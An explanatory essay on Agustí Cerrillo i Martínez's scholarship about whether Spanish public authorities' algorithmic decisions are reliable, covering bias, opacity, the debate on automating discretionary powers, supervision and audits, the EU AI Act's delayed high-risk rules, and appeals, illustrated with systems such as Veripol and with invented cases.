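# Agustí Cerrillo i Martínez on whether public decisions made by algorithms can be relied on

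## What can go wrong when an algorithm decides: Cerrillo's first account (2019 to early 2020)

Public authorities make very large numbers of decisions about individual people, such as who receives a benefit, who pays a fine and which child gets a place at which school. They now give part of this work to algorithms, which are procedures that follow a set of rules to turn data into a result. Agustí Cerrillo i Martínez, professor of administrative law at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC), has written since 2019 about whether people can rely on these results. Reliability here means how far people can trust decisions to be correct, lawful and free of unjustified bias.

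Cerrillo has also researched electronic government, public transparency and the prevention of corruption, and has led publicly funded projects on big data and on bias in personalised public services. He first set out the risks mainly in two short texts. In a 2019 article, *Challenges and opportunities in the use of artificial intelligence in public administration*, he names five problems: lack of transparency, bias and discrimination, weaker guarantees in administrative procedures, liability for damage, and the effect on public jobs. In *Retos del uso de la inteligencia artificial en las administraciones públicas* ("Challenges of the use of artificial intelligence in public administrations"), a February 2020 teaching text for UOC students, he explains how bias and opacity arise. These two problems bear most directly on reliability.

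### What counts as an automated decision

Spanish law provided for decisions made without people well before the current interest in AI. The General Tax Law of 2003 allowed the tax authorities to act automatically, and a 2007 law on electronic public services extended this to the administration in general. Article 41 of Law 40/2015, on the legal regime of the public sector, now defines "automated administrative action". In a later chapter, *Actividad administrativa automatizada y utilización de algoritmos*, Cerrillo divides the definition into three elements, all of which must be present.

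The authority must carry out the act wholly by electronic means. Law 40/2015 does not define electronic means, so Cerrillo turns to the repealed 2007 law, whose definition covers practically any equipment that produces, stores or transmits data. The act must also belong to an administrative procedure, the formal sequence of steps from the opening of a case to its resolution. Article 41 does not strictly cover a city's use of computers to run its buses, because that automates a service. Finally, no public employee may intervene directly in the particular act, although people still design the program and an office is responsible for it.

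Jurists have disagreed about this last element, but Cerrillo regards the question as settled in favour of Martín Delgado, who argued in 2009 that automated action is perfectly compatible with the modern concept of an administrative act. Martín Delgado was replying to the jurist Parada Vázquez, who had argued in 1999 that machines cannot produce an administrative act, because such an act expresses a will and machines have none.

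Much of what authorities do with AI still falls outside the definition. Cerrillo notes in his textbook chapter *Actuación automatizada, robotizada e inteligente* (2026) that they usually use it as support. An algorithm produces a forecast or a score, and the official with the legal power to decide bases the decision on it. Article 41 applies only when the algorithm adopts the act without human intervention. This distinction matters more for the legal regime than for the risk of error, since an official who has a few minutes per file and cannot check a score may pass on its mistakes much as a fully automatic system would.

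### From programmed rules to machine learning

In the teaching text, Cerrillo i Martínez distinguishes two generations of algorithm. The older generation consists of rule-based expert systems, in which specialists state the norms and criteria for a decision and programmers write them into the code. For example, if a benefit goes to households below a certain income, the program compares each applicant's income with that threshold.

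In machine learning, the program searches the available data for patterns and correlations and builds a model from them, so nobody writes the decisive rules. Its developers test the model's quality statistically, improve it if necessary, and then apply it to new cases. Deep learning, a more advanced form, uses large neural networks and enormous amounts of data, and its users cannot easily find out why it gave a particular result.

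Cerrillo's list of Spanish systems includes three from policing and prisons. VioGén, run by the State Secretariat for Security, tracks cases of gender violence. Police officers ask the victim a series of questions, and software turns the answers into a risk score from no risk to extreme risk. The risk level determines what protection she receives, as Spain in English's *Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025) explains. RisCanvi, a Catalan government system, assesses risks relating to the prison population. Veripol was a National Police tool for detecting false reports of violent robbery. Cerrillo mentioned all three as examples of use, not of failure. They have since drawn closer scrutiny, including a human-rights evaluation of all three, *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, which Martínez Garay coordinated.

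Veripol shows how learning from data works in practice. According to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025), the developers took 1,122 theft reports from 2015, of which 534 were true and 588 false. They simplified the texts for automatic processing, dropped every word that occurred in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of them, and used statistical regression to find which of the remaining words were associated with lying. Veripol treated "lawyer" and "insurance" as signs that a report was false, and "bus" and "number plate" as signs that it was true. No police officer or legislator had written these rules. In a pilot in Málaga and Murcia in June 2017, complainants confessed to lying in 83.54% of the reports that Veripol had marked as false. That figure is high, but it covers only the marked reports, so it doesn't measure how many false ones Veripol missed.

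### The causes of wrong and biased decisions

Cerrillo starts with data. In the teaching text, he writes that algorithms are only as precise as the data they work with, and that data are the most common cause of discrimination when authorities use AI. He then distinguishes several faults that are easy to confuse.

**Wrong or poor data.** Data quality means how accurate, complete, current and representative the data are for the decision being made. Diana-Urania Galetta, an administrative lawyer at the University of Milan, gives an example of poor data in *Decisión administrativa algorítmica discriminatoria y datos*. After a school reform in 2015, Italy used a simple rule-based algorithm to assign teachers to schools according to their preferences and the vacancies available. The vacancy data were sometimes wrong or out of date, and so were some of the data on teachers' training. Some teachers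 were assigned to schools very far from where they had asked to go, and a great many of them appealed. The case shows that an algorithm can go badly wrong even without machine learning, though Galetta blames faults in the design as well as the data.

Completeness is harder to check, because nothing in an incomplete file looks wrong. The Spanish interior ministry has been revising VioGén's risk factors after studying dozens of killings and attempted killings, as Borraz reported in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (2026). The new assessment's indicators include digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). The ministry evidently thought the existing assessment could miss danger even when every recorded answer was true.

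Veripol illustrates the risk of unrepresentative data. False reports made up 52% of the sample its developers used, but of the 49,702 complaints that officers ran through the tool in 2019, the police concluded that only 2,338, or about 5%, were false. The police may well have missed some lies, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Researchers at the University of Valencia, whose criticisms Civio summarises, also objected that about a thousand reports were a small sample for a country with about 60,000 violent robberies a year, and that the tool ignored differences in language across Spain.

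Poor data affect the two generations of algorithm differently. In a rule-based program, Galetta explains, a wrong entry leads directly and fairly predictably to a wrong result. In machine learning, systematic errors in the training data become part of the model, which cannot detect them and tends to reproduce and amplify them in later cases.

**Badly weighted data** can lead to a wrong decision even when every fact is correct, because some facts count for too much or too little. Cerrillo gives no example, but Spanish prisons use an instrument, separate from RisCanvi, that shows the problem. It helps decide on temporary release, and Civio found that it classifies foreign prisoners without ties as high risk even if they have no other risk factor. Correcting errors in such a prisoner's file might therefore not change the score. Julià-Pijoan notes in *Cuando un algoritmo opaco decide si un preso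 está listo para reinsertarse* (2026) that the instrument dates from the early 1990s. More than 200 court rulings cited it in 2024.

**Data that record existing inequality.** Data can describe the past accurately and still be a bad guide to what an authority should do, because the past included discrimination. Cerrillo observes that authorities may carry this discrimination into an algorithm, knowingly or not. His two examples are Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned racist and sexist remarks from Twitter users, and Google Photos, which had confused black people with apes. Both are consumer products, and he cites no Spanish administrative decision that a court or an inspector had found discriminatory. In early 2020, his case about public decisions rested more on reasoning about how the technology works than on a record of harm.

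**Bias from designers or users.** The people who design or use an algorithm can also bias it, deliberately or not. A designer might do so by choosing what the program looks for. The user's part gets less attention, and Cerrillo leaves it out of the shorter list in his 2026 chapter, but Veripol suggests he was right to include it the first time. The Valencia researchers pointed out that the tool analysed a text written by the police officer rather than the complainant's own words. An officer who doubted the story could have biased the result by how he wrote it down.

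The teaching text barely distinguishes bias from discrimination, whereas in 2026 Cerrillo says that a bias can lead to discrimination if the law does not justify it. The later wording is better because a bias can be deliberate and lawful, as in a grant scheme that favours large families.

An invented case shows how a data error differs from a bias. Suppose a regional government pays a housing benefit to households with an income below €12,000 a year. A rule-based program reads each applicant's income from a register. Marta earns €9,000, but the register still shows the €19,000 salary from a job she has lost, so the program refuses her. The rule is sound, but the income figure is wrong. Marta can prove this with a payslip, and once somebody corrects the register, the program will reach the right decision.

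The same government then trains a second program on old files to pick out likely fraud, and suspends payment to anyone with a high score. Two districts have 1,000 recipients each, and 2% cheat in both. In the past, inspectors checked 600 people in the northern district and only 200 in the southern one, so they found 12 cases in the north and 4 in the south. A program that compares recorded fraud per recipient will rate the north as three times as risky. Youssef lives there, and he loses his payments for some months. His file contains no false statement, so he has nothing to correct. The fault appears only when somebody compares how many people the inspectors checked in each district.

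The two kinds of fault can also overlap. If the register records all job losses late, the error in Marta's case becomes a bias against everyone who has recently become unemployed. Cerrillo warns that a fault in an automated system's design or data can do widespread damage, because the same system decides for many people.

### Three sources of opacity

Opacity makes such errors more worrying because it makes them harder to find. An algorithm is opaque when people cannot obtain or cannot understand information on how it works. Cerrillo i Martínez traces this opacity to three sources.

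Often people have no access to an algorithm because the authority has made no information about it available. Even when they have access, they may not understand what they get. Source code is of no use to most citizens, and with complex machine learning it can be technically almost impossible to establish which data led to a given result. Sometimes the opacity is deliberate. Companies protect trade secrets, and public contractors insist on confidentiality clauses or deliver closed software without the source code. Authorities may fear that people who know the criteria will get round them, or may want to keep their deliberations confidential, which is a ground for refusal under the Spanish transparency law of 2013.

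How hard an error is to detect depends on its source. In the invented case, Marta can find the mistake just by learning which income figure the program used. Youssef would have to learn that his district counted against him and how heavily, and then obtain other people's results, which are not in his own file. An authority that relies on an outside supplier's closed software may be no better able to detect the bias than he is. Opacity therefore makes bias harder to discover than simple mistakes, and the people harmed by bias may never suspect it.

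Veripol again shows how hard it can be to get information about an algorithm. Civio asked the interior ministry for the technical specifications in February 2023, and the ministry refused. That October the Council for Transparency and Good Governance, which hears complaints about such refusals, ordered the ministry to hand them over, but it sent links to press releases instead. The police stopped using the tool in October 2024. The stated reason was that it had no validity in judicial proceedings. The ministry still declined to release figures on its use.

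Cerrillo overstates how common opacity is when he writes that it is the norm for algorithms. A rule-based program that applies a published income threshold need not be opaque unless the authority withholds the program. In the 2026 chapter he says only that machine-learning algorithms can be opaque.

### The remedies he proposed

In the teaching text, Cerrillo proposed remedies for bias in a single sentence. He wrote that authorities can improve the quality of their data, design algorithms with special attention to possible discrimination, and encourage those affected to participate in decisions made with algorithms. He did not yet say who should check the data or how often, what measure would reveal discrimination, or at what stage people should participate.

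The gaps matter because the remedies do not all fix the same faults. Better data would have protected Marta, but would have done little for Youssef if "better" meant only free of mistakes, since the fraud records were accurate but incomplete. A designer who looked for discrimination might have noticed the difference in inspection rates, and so might the residents of the northern district, who presumably knew how often inspectors visited them. But the residents could have done so only if the government had consulted them before it built the program. Cerrillo's phrase refers to participation in the decisions, which could mean only a hearing for each applicant.

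The teaching text offers even less on opacity, mentioning mechanisms for strengthening transparency but naming none. Cerrillo had gone further in another article, *How Can We Open The Black Box Of Public Administration?* (2019). It describes ways to give citizens access to the contents of algorithms and information about how they work, and ways to hold authorities to account for the decisions. It also suggests an institutional framework to promote both.

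Cerrillo at least outlines his remaining proposal, that authorities should go through a process of reflection before automating a decision. He argues that the benefits of AI do not mean they should automate every decision. They should consider whether it is appropriate to hand over one that the legislature expected people to take, define the system's purpose, and assess the risks. He also gives weight to the precautionary principle, under which an authority may restrict or reject an innovation until somebody can show that it will do no harm.

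This is still a weak safeguard, because Cerrillo only recommends that authorities reflect and attaches no consequence if they don't. He also does not say which answers should lead an authority to leave a decision to a person, a question he took up in his article on reliability the same year.

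## When may an algorithm decide? The 2020 article and the debate on discretion

Spanish law gives little guidance on which decisions an authority may leave to a machine. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 neither limits the kinds of act that an authority may automate nor requires it to automate any. Cerrillo addressed the question in a 2020 article in the *European Review of Digital Administration and Law*, *¿Son fiables las decisiones de las Administraciones públicas adoptadas por algoritmos?* ("Are the decisions that public administrations make with algorithms reliable?"). He gave his answer again in a later chapter on automated administrative activity, published in *Las políticas de buen gobierno en Andalucía (I)* (Castillo Blanco, Castillo Ramos-Bossini and colleagues, 2022). The account below is based on that chapter.

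Spanish jurists disagree mostly about discretion. A power is rule-bound if the law fixes the outcome once the authority knows the facts, as with Marta's housing benefit. A power is discretionary if it lets the authority choose among lawful outcomes, as when deciding where to build a health centre. Hardly anyone now objects to automating rule-bound decisions.

### The equal-or-better-quality test

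Cerrillo thinks no single answer fits all discretionary decisions. He argues that an authority may automate such a decision if the machine would decide at least as well as people could, and that it should consider several factors to judge this.

Machines suit analytical work, but Cerrillo i Martínez thought them unsuited to complex reasoning, such as weighing one interest against another. He wrote that AI can be much more efficient than people in simple settings, even with some uncertainty, but that people should decide when the setting is complex, the uncertainty is high, or the data is scarce or poor. He also thought people should make any decision that requires empathy or common sense to be made well, because the algorithms of the time had neither.

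The authority then has to compare all this with the state of the technology. Cerrillo noted in the chapter that some algorithms, such as those that steer self-driving cars, could already make complex judgements, and that others could analyse emotions. He therefore said his conclusions were neither absolute nor permanent. He also recommended analysing the risks to other principles and interests. If a machine can't make a decision well enough, the authority can still use it to prepare the decision, which an official then makes.

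These factors are best read as ways of predicting quality. A system shown to make better decisions than officials in a complex setting would pass the test, even though Cerrillo expected most systems to fail it in such settings.

He adds that the precautionary principle must govern the whole analysis. Here that presumably means that a person keeps the decision unless the authority can show that the machine is good enough. He does not discuss a drawback of the principle. If it is applied only to the innovation, it leaves out the harm that human decisions can do, for instance when applicants wait a year for money they need now.

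### A boiler grant and a child at risk

Two invented cases show how the test works. In the first, a regional government pays €1,500 towards a new boiler to every applicant who owns and lives in the home, has a boiler more than 15 years old and uses a registered installer. The law fixes the outcome, the setting is simple, and checking the conditions requires no empathy. A program should decide these applications at least as well as an official, and much faster.

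Faulty data can still lead to a wrong decision. Rosa's flat belonged to her husband, who died in the spring, and the land register still names him as the owner, so the program refuses her application. An official who telephoned her would have understood the problem in a minute. The government could let the program approve applications when all the records agree and pass the rest to a person. Cerrillo writes about types of decision, but his factors work just as well for sorting individual files.

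In the second case, a teacher reports bruises on Nil, who is eight. His mother says he fell off his bicycle. The authority could leave him at home with support, place him with his grandmother, or take him into residential care. Nearly every factor favours a human decision. The file contains four short reports, two of which contradict each other. Somebody has to judge whether the mother is telling the truth and how Nil would cope with leaving her. A mistake in either direction could do lasting damage, so the precautionary principle matters more than in the boiler case. Software could still find an earlier report from another town or summarise the file for the social worker.

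Under Cerrillo's test, the answer to when an algorithm may decide might be different in ten years. Some of his colleagues would prefer a fixed rule.

### The case for keeping discretion human

Julián Valero Torrijos argued in 2007 that authorities could automate rule-bound decisions but not discretionary ones. Felio Bauzá Martorell argued similarly in 2017, and Cerrillo i Martínez quotes his reason, which is that automation is for simple acts that require no weighing of interests. This rule is easy to apply, and it made sense for programs that could only follow instructions written in advance.

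Juli Ponce Solé, professor of administrative law at the University of Barcelona, has developed the position furthest. In 2019 he called for a "reserve of humanity", meaning that the law should keep certain decisions for human beings, and recommended a ban on using AI to exercise discretionary powers. He explains why in *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial* (Ponce Solé, 2024). The ban would cover only full automation, since he accepts AI as support for a human decision. He would also let parliament make exceptions by express law if it justified them.

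Ponce starts from the right to good administration, which Spanish and European courts recognise. This right obliges authorities to take due care, which means gathering the necessary information, considering every relevant factor, giving each its proper weight and ignoring the rest. On this view, discretion is a duty to look for the best decision in the particular case. A rule-based program can't do that because its designers settled the weights before the case arose, which English lawyers call "fettering" discretion.

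Ponce finds a Spanish parallel in a 2015 Supreme Court judgment. A statute had given the authorities discretion in revising the prices of certain medicines. The government then issued a decree that reduced the revision to an automatic calculation with a single parameter, and the court annulled that provision. No computer was involved, but a program with a fixed formula would remove discretion in the same way.

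Cerrillo makes different arguments against machine learning. He writes that machines can imitate empathy but don't have it, and that without it a decision-maker may fail to grasp that a person is poor, ill or confused. Machines also cannot make what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abductive inferences, which use common sense to guess the most likely explanation of incomplete facts. And when nobody can understand how a system works, it cannot supply the legal reasons that a discretionary decision needs.

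The law also requires authorities to hear people before deciding against them, and Ponce thinks that only a human can properly consider what they say. He would therefore not allow full automation of any procedure that includes a hearing, even for decisions that involve no discretion. He also repeats a warning from another scholar, McCann, that officials will be tempted to avoid responsibility by blaming the machine.

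Ponce finished the article in early 2024 and limited it to the technology of the time. The claim about abduction is now the weakest of these arguments, because current language models routinely generate both explanations for incomplete facts and questions whose answers would decide between those explanations. The arguments from the hearing and from individual attention depend much less on what the technology can do.

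Empathy is harder to assess. In Ponce's account, it matters legally because it leads the decision-maker to notice relevant facts about a person. A system that reliably took account of Rosa's bereavement would seem to satisfy the duty to consider such facts, whether or not it felt anything. But Ponce also connects empathy with human dignity, and he may well think that people are owed a decision by someone who can understand them. Greater accuracy would not answer that objection. Cerrillo's test does not address it, because he compares the quality of decisions and gives no independent weight to who makes them.

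### The case for wider automation

In 2009, Isaac Martín Delgado proposed an intermediate position that would allow automation where discretion is slight, as in "technical discretion", where an authority applies specialist knowledge. Spanish lawyers often use the term for the marking of public examinations. Ponce rejects this exception because experts often disagree, and when they do, the authority still has a real choice to make. His objection is convincing for marking essays but much less so for marking multiple-choice papers, which involves little discretion.

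Alejandro Huergo Lora wrote in 2020 that authorities may use algorithmic predictions "among other factors" when they exercise discretion. This claim is modest, because a system whose prediction is only one of the things an official considers is supporting a human decision, which Ponce also permits. In 2023 Huergo added that statistical AI makes sense precisely where the authority has some discretion or must apply a vague legal concept.

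Eduardo Gamero Casado disagrees with Ponce more directly. In a passage that Ponce quotes, he sees no objection in principle to automating discretionary decisions, except in fields where the law forbids it. He argues that discretion exists to let an authority adapt to circumstances, and that a well-designed system may be the best way to do so. This partly answers the complaint about fettering, but a system can adapt only to circumstances that its designers foresaw or that it receives information about, and the designers of the boiler program did not think of widows.

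Andrés Boix Palop goes further and expects AI to improve quality most in discretionary decisions. There is some logic to this, since if the law already fixes the right answer, a machine can give it faster and with fewer errors but can't find a better one. But Boix would also subject the algorithms to the safeguards that apply to regulations.

Cerrillo accepts in principle that a machine may exercise discretion, which puts him closer to this group than to Ponce, but in practice he reserves highly discretionary decisions for people, much as Ponce does. Both appeal to the precautionary principle. Ponce concludes from it that the law should prohibit full automation until parliament decides otherwise, while Cerrillo would let each authority justify using it.

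### Where regional laws draw the line

Several regions have now settled part of the argument by statute, and the 2026 manual by Cerrillo Martínez covers three recent laws. The Balearic Law 7/2024 forbids authorities to make value judgements by automated administrative action, without exception. Under the Galician Law 2/2025, authorities may in principle use AI to adopt formal administrative acts only where the act requires no subjective assessment of the circumstances and no legal interpretation. Law 4/2025 of Castilla-La Mancha sets a similar limit, but lets authorities use AI beyond it if a person validates the decision.

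None of these limits exactly matches the line between rule-bound and discretionary powers. Rosa's grant involves no discretion, but somebody has to decide whether a widow counts as the owner before she has registered her inheritance. That requires legal interpretation, so in Galicia an AI system could not normally decide her case. The Balearic rule is broader in another way, because it applies to all automated action, including simple programs that use no AI.

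The laws also limit the use of Cerrillo's test. In the Balearic Islands, a system would be unlawful even if it made better value judgements than any official, so the test can serve only as an argument for changing the law. Galicia's law is slightly less strict because it includes the words "in principle".

Cerrillo had found more scope for automating discretionary decisions in older regional laws. Catalonia's 2010 law permits automation of acts that a program can adopt using objective criteria and parameters, and he thought this might include some discretionary decisions. He also thought Aragon's 2021 law might allow some to be automated, because it provides for rules on how to model algorithms. That reading is generous, since the same law excludes decisions that need subjective criteria.

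Nationally there is only the non-binding Digital Rights Charter, which the government approved in July 2021. In it, the government promises to promote a right to have people make discretionary decisions, unless legal rules provide for automation with adequate safeguards.

### Do officials make fewer mistakes?

In the manual, Cerrillo Martínez again says that there is probably no single answer, but he compares AI with people on efficiency and errors instead of quality. He writes that AI is more efficient in simple settings or where data are plentiful, and that it can already carry out complex analysis in a fraction of a second. But where uncertainty is great or the data are imprecise or poor, he says that its errors are "far greater" than those of public employees.

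He cites no measurement for this, and it is doubtful as a general claim. Poor data mislead officials too. When Italy assigned teachers to schools from faulty lists of vacancies, an official using the same lists would have sent many of them to the same wrong places. An official does better only by going beyond the data, for example by telephoning the school, which many officials don't have time to do.

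This advantage is no longer exclusively human. Cerrillo mentions in the manual that some conversational systems now use generative AI to compose their own answers. Such a system can detect that two documents conflict and request a third from the applicant. The comparison between humans and AI therefore depends on which system an authority uses and what information that system can request, so no single error rate applies to all AI.

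Officials also have weaknesses. Ponce Solé, who is far from an advocate of automation, lists fatigue, cognitive bias and what Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call noise, meaning unwanted differences between decisions in similar cases. Noise may well be worst when a file contains little information, because each official fills the gaps differently.

Cerrillo's claim still has some merit. Ponce recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose computers reported an American missile launch in September 1983. Petrov correctly judged that it was a false alarm and did not act on it. His case shows that a person can recognise a false reading that a machine accepts, but not how often officials manage this. Ponce also mentions drivers who died in the desert because they trusted their navigation systems.

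Cerrillo's warning about the scale of automated faults is a better argument. He may often be right if he means the total harm from a fault rather than the share of wrong decisions.

### Who would measure equal quality?

For the boiler grant, reviewers could compare the officials and the program fairly by taking 1,000 applications, obtaining all the documents and working out the correct result in each. Suppose the officials got 40 wrong and the program 20, but 15 of the program's mistakes concerned the 50 applicants who were recently widowed. The program would make half as many mistakes overall, but its error rate for widowed applicants would be 30%, against about 4% for the officials if their mistakes were spread evenly. Whether the program's decisions are of "equal quality" then depends on whether the reviewers look only at the average, and Cerrillo doesn't say whether they should.

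Nil's case is much harder, because no reviewer can look up the right answer. If the authority takes him into care and he does well, nobody will ever know how he would have done at home. The authority could compare the system's recommendations with past decisions by social workers, but a system that repeated their mistakes would then score higher than one that corrected them.

Experienced social workers could instead judge a mix of human and machine decisions without knowing which was which. This would be a better test, but they would disagree about how much risk is acceptable to keep a family together. Whoever chose the social workers or wrote their instructions would partly settle that question in advance.

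Ponce's account of due care offers a partial solution. Even if reviewers disagree about the result, they can check whether a decision-maker gathered the necessary information, considered the relevant facts and ignored the irrelevant ones. They can apply the same checks to a social worker and to a machine. But they would still have no agreed measure of how much weight each factor should get, which is most of the difficulty in child protection.

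Cerrillo does not say in his chapter who should judge whether a system passes. An authority that does so itself will be assessing a system it has already paid for and hopes will save money. It would be better for parliament to define quality in a given field and name an independent body to measure it. Parliament could do this through the framework law that Ponce, under the slogan "No Automation Without Representation", wants instead of a separate statute for every system. Until someone does that for decisions like Nil's, an authority cannot show that a machine matches its social workers, and under the precautionary principle the social workers should keep deciding.

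## Supervision, audit and appeal as safeguards (2021 onward)

Cerrillo wants controls on automated decisions partly because they can go wrong on a large scale. In the 2026 manual, he gives the example of a national centre, set up under a 2007 ministerial order, that processes speeding cases detected by cameras and has handled more than 20 million reports automatically. He gives no error rate, but if 0.5% of the reports were wrong, a rate invented here for illustration, more than 100,000 would be wrong.

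Officials with the same error rate would also make 100,000 mistakes, so the total doesn't in itself count against automation. But officials' mistakes vary from file to file, at least in part, whereas a camera that reads 8 km/h too high repeats the same error for every driver until someone checks it. In his chapter on Spain for *Controles jurídicos sobre las decisiones algorítmicas de la Administración pública*, by Gardini, Antik and colleagues (2025), Alejandro Huergo Lora thinks that programs reduce the risk of error in rule-bound decisions, but that any mistake in a program recurs each time an authority uses it. Because the mistake is the same each time, the authority can correct it for everyone and search its records for the people affected once somebody finds it, so early detection matters a great deal.

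Cerrillo adds that a machine learning system that keeps learning from new data makes it harder for people to form a reasonable expectation of what an authority will decide, which the principle of legal certainty requires. Two families in identical circumstances might apply for the same benefit in March and October and get different results, although nobody had changed the rules. An authority could avoid much of this by freezing the model and testing each new version before using it, but somebody would have to be responsible for the tests.

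### Before use: naming who is responsible

Article 41.2 of Law 40/2015 requires an authority, before it automates an act, to name the body or bodies in charge of the system's specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control. The authority must also name the body that will answer for the act if someone challenges it. The article sets no standard for how well the system must perform. It also allows a single body to hold all these roles, so the office that ordered a program may also check it.

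A 2021 royal decree adds a few requirements for the national administration. The head of the responsible body must authorise the automation in a resolution that lists the available appeals and establishes adequate measures to protect people's rights. Under the decree, the same official decides what is adequate.

Cerrillo recommends impact assessments, in which an authority works out in advance whom a system might harm and how, as one form of supervision. Article 41.2 does not mention them, but Article 23 of Law 15/2022, on equal treatment, provides for assessments that look for discriminatory bias. Law 15/2022 was the first Spanish law to mention the use of AI by public authorities, but it directs them only to "favour" mechanisms that take account of bias, transparency and accountability, and only where this is technically feasible. In *Spain*, a country report in English, Cerrillo-i-Martínez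 (2026) criticises the law for relying on general principles and non-binding texts instead of giving authorities specific guidance.

He is right, as Youssef's case shows. In its assessment, an authority could easily check the data for mistakes, find none and approve the program without comparing inspection rates between the districts.

Some regional and local rules are firmer. A 2024 Valencian law requires that every AI system's risks and effects on rights be evaluated before the regional administration starts using it. Barcelona's city council has committed, in an internal protocol, to an impact assessment for each high-risk system.

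### During use: what can a supervisor catch?

The bodies named under article 41.2 must maintain the system, supervise it and control its quality. The article provides for an audit of the system and its source code only "where appropriate", which Cerrillo-i-Martínez takes to mean that authorities may choose whether to have one. This is probably the biggest gap in the article, because an audit is the control most likely to reveal a fault that doesn't show in any single case file.

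Cerrillo writes in the manual that human supervision must accompany the use of AI to guarantee reliable results and lawful use, but this is more his own view than a general rule of Spanish law. In *Spain*, completed in October 2024, he acknowledged that the legislation did not yet require human intervention. Some regions have since required it for certain decisions. The non-binding Digital Rights Charter includes rights to request human supervision and challenge automated decisions.

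European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right broadly. Huergo reads the ruling as covering decisions on which a system had a determining influence, even if a person formally made them.

The court had good reason to look past the formal position, since the person may add very little. Huergo suggests that an official may be afraid to depart from a system's assessment. An official who treats a case as low risk after the system rated it high is easy to blame if something terrible happens. Confirming a draft is also less work than writing a new one. The Charter could make this worse, because it gives people a right to an explanation when an official departs from a system's proposal, so an official who agrees has less to explain.

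Huergo says this may happen but gives no figures. Even the share of proposals that officials accept would not show whether it does, because an official who accepts 98 out of 100 is doing excellent work if the other two were the only wrong ones. An authority could learn more by adding 50 files with known mistakes to the ordinary ones. If reviewers caught only 10, the authority would know that they had missed four-fifths of these mistakes. Article 41.2 does not require such a test.

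Checking files one by one also has limits that even better reviewers could not overcome. Officials would need about 670,000 hours to spend two minutes on each of 20 million speeding reports. Even then, they would be unlikely to notice a camera that reads too high, because each of its reports would look normal. Someone who compared that camera with others nearby might notice the error within a week. Cerrillo's idea of supervision helps here because it covers the system's design and operation as well as individual decisions.

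Cerrillo i Martínez warns that this broader supervision will depend on each authority's knowledge and resources. These vary widely. *Robots, asistentes virtuais e automatización das administracións públicas* (Cerrillo i Martínez, 2021) mentions Rois, a small Galician municipality that has a software robot for filling in forms and cross-checking databases. A council of that size is unlikely to employ anyone who could audit a machine-learning system.

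Cerrillo sees the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence as a response to this problem. Parliament provided for the agency in the 2022 budget law, and its statutes date from August 2023. It is independent of the authorities it supervises, and its task is to ensure that AI systems comply with Spanish and European rules. It can only partly make up for a council's lack of experts, because someone at the council still has to notice when something is wrong in day-to-day work. How much the agency can demand also depends on which rules are in force.

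### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 will eventually close some of these gaps. It places the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, and Cerrillo Martínez expects these to include many that public authorities use, such as those for deciding school admissions or eligibility for public services. The people who supervise a high-risk system must be able to understand it, be aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and be free to override it. A public body must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

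None of these duties applies yet to such systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published just one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it keeps up to date.

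According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk rules will cover a system that was on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are modified. If VioGén counts as AI under the Act, it could therefore run until 2030 without meeting the high-risk rules.

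Other parts of the Act already bind public authorities. Bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people they are dealing with a machine, and regulators have been able to enforce the bans, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported.

The Omnibus also changed two rules that affect supervision. The Act used to require organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, but they now only have to take measures to support that knowledge. This weakens the law on the point that worries Cerrillo. The second change extends permission to process sensitive data, where strictly necessary, beyond developers of high-risk systems to other developers and organisations that use AI. This is more helpful, because an authority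 may need data it could not otherwise use, such as people's ethnic origin, to find out whether a system discriminates. The regulation's preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and have only given the EU more time. That delay harms people who depend on public decisions. Article 41.2 covers only acts that a machine adopts alone, but authorities mostly use AI to advise an official. Until December 2027, an advisory tool for deciding who gets a benefit falls under neither article 41.2 nor the high-risk rules, so the most common use of AI has some of the weakest controls.

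Even when the Act applies in full, administrative law will still have to determine when an authority may use AI. Huergo compares the Act to safety standards for cars, which do not determine when the police may drive one.

### After the decision: appeals and courts

People can challenge an automated act as they would any other, through an administrative appeal or in the administrative courts. They can also claim compensation from the authority for harm they had no legal duty to bear, without having to show that a particular official was at fault.

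In the volume by Gardini and colleagues, Huergo reports that appeals have corrected errors made by Alfa Premium, a system that the Spanish Social Security uses to calculate retirement pensions. Applications used to take months, during which new pensioners had no income. The system has ended that wait, but faulty programming has occasionally led it to miscalculate a pension.

But an appeal normally corrects one person's pension and leaves the program unchanged. Suppose that one in twenty of the drivers in the invented example of 100,000 wrong reports appealed and won. Appeals would correct 5,000 reports and leave 95,000 standing. Article 41.2 doesn't oblige the body that loses an appeal to find out whether the system made the same mistake elsewhere. A duty to do so would be a small burden, and each successful appeal would then lead to a check of the whole system.

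Some uses of algorithms are largely closed to appeal. Tax and labour inspectors, for example, use algorithms to detect possible offences and decide where to look. Huergo explains that nobody can separately challenge the decision to open penalty proceedings, and that a penalty for a real offence stands even if inspectors never looked at other offenders. Youssef could contest the suspension of his payments, but he would have had no decision to appeal if the program had only sent an inspector to his door every few months.

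Huergo believes Spanish courts have the powers they need. When the law fixes the result, as with a pension, a judge can work out the correct figure without examining the program. In other cases the decision is lawful only if the program worked properly. For example, if software draws lots to choose the members of an examination board, an expert may have to check that every candidate had the same chance. In that case, the court can order access to the system.

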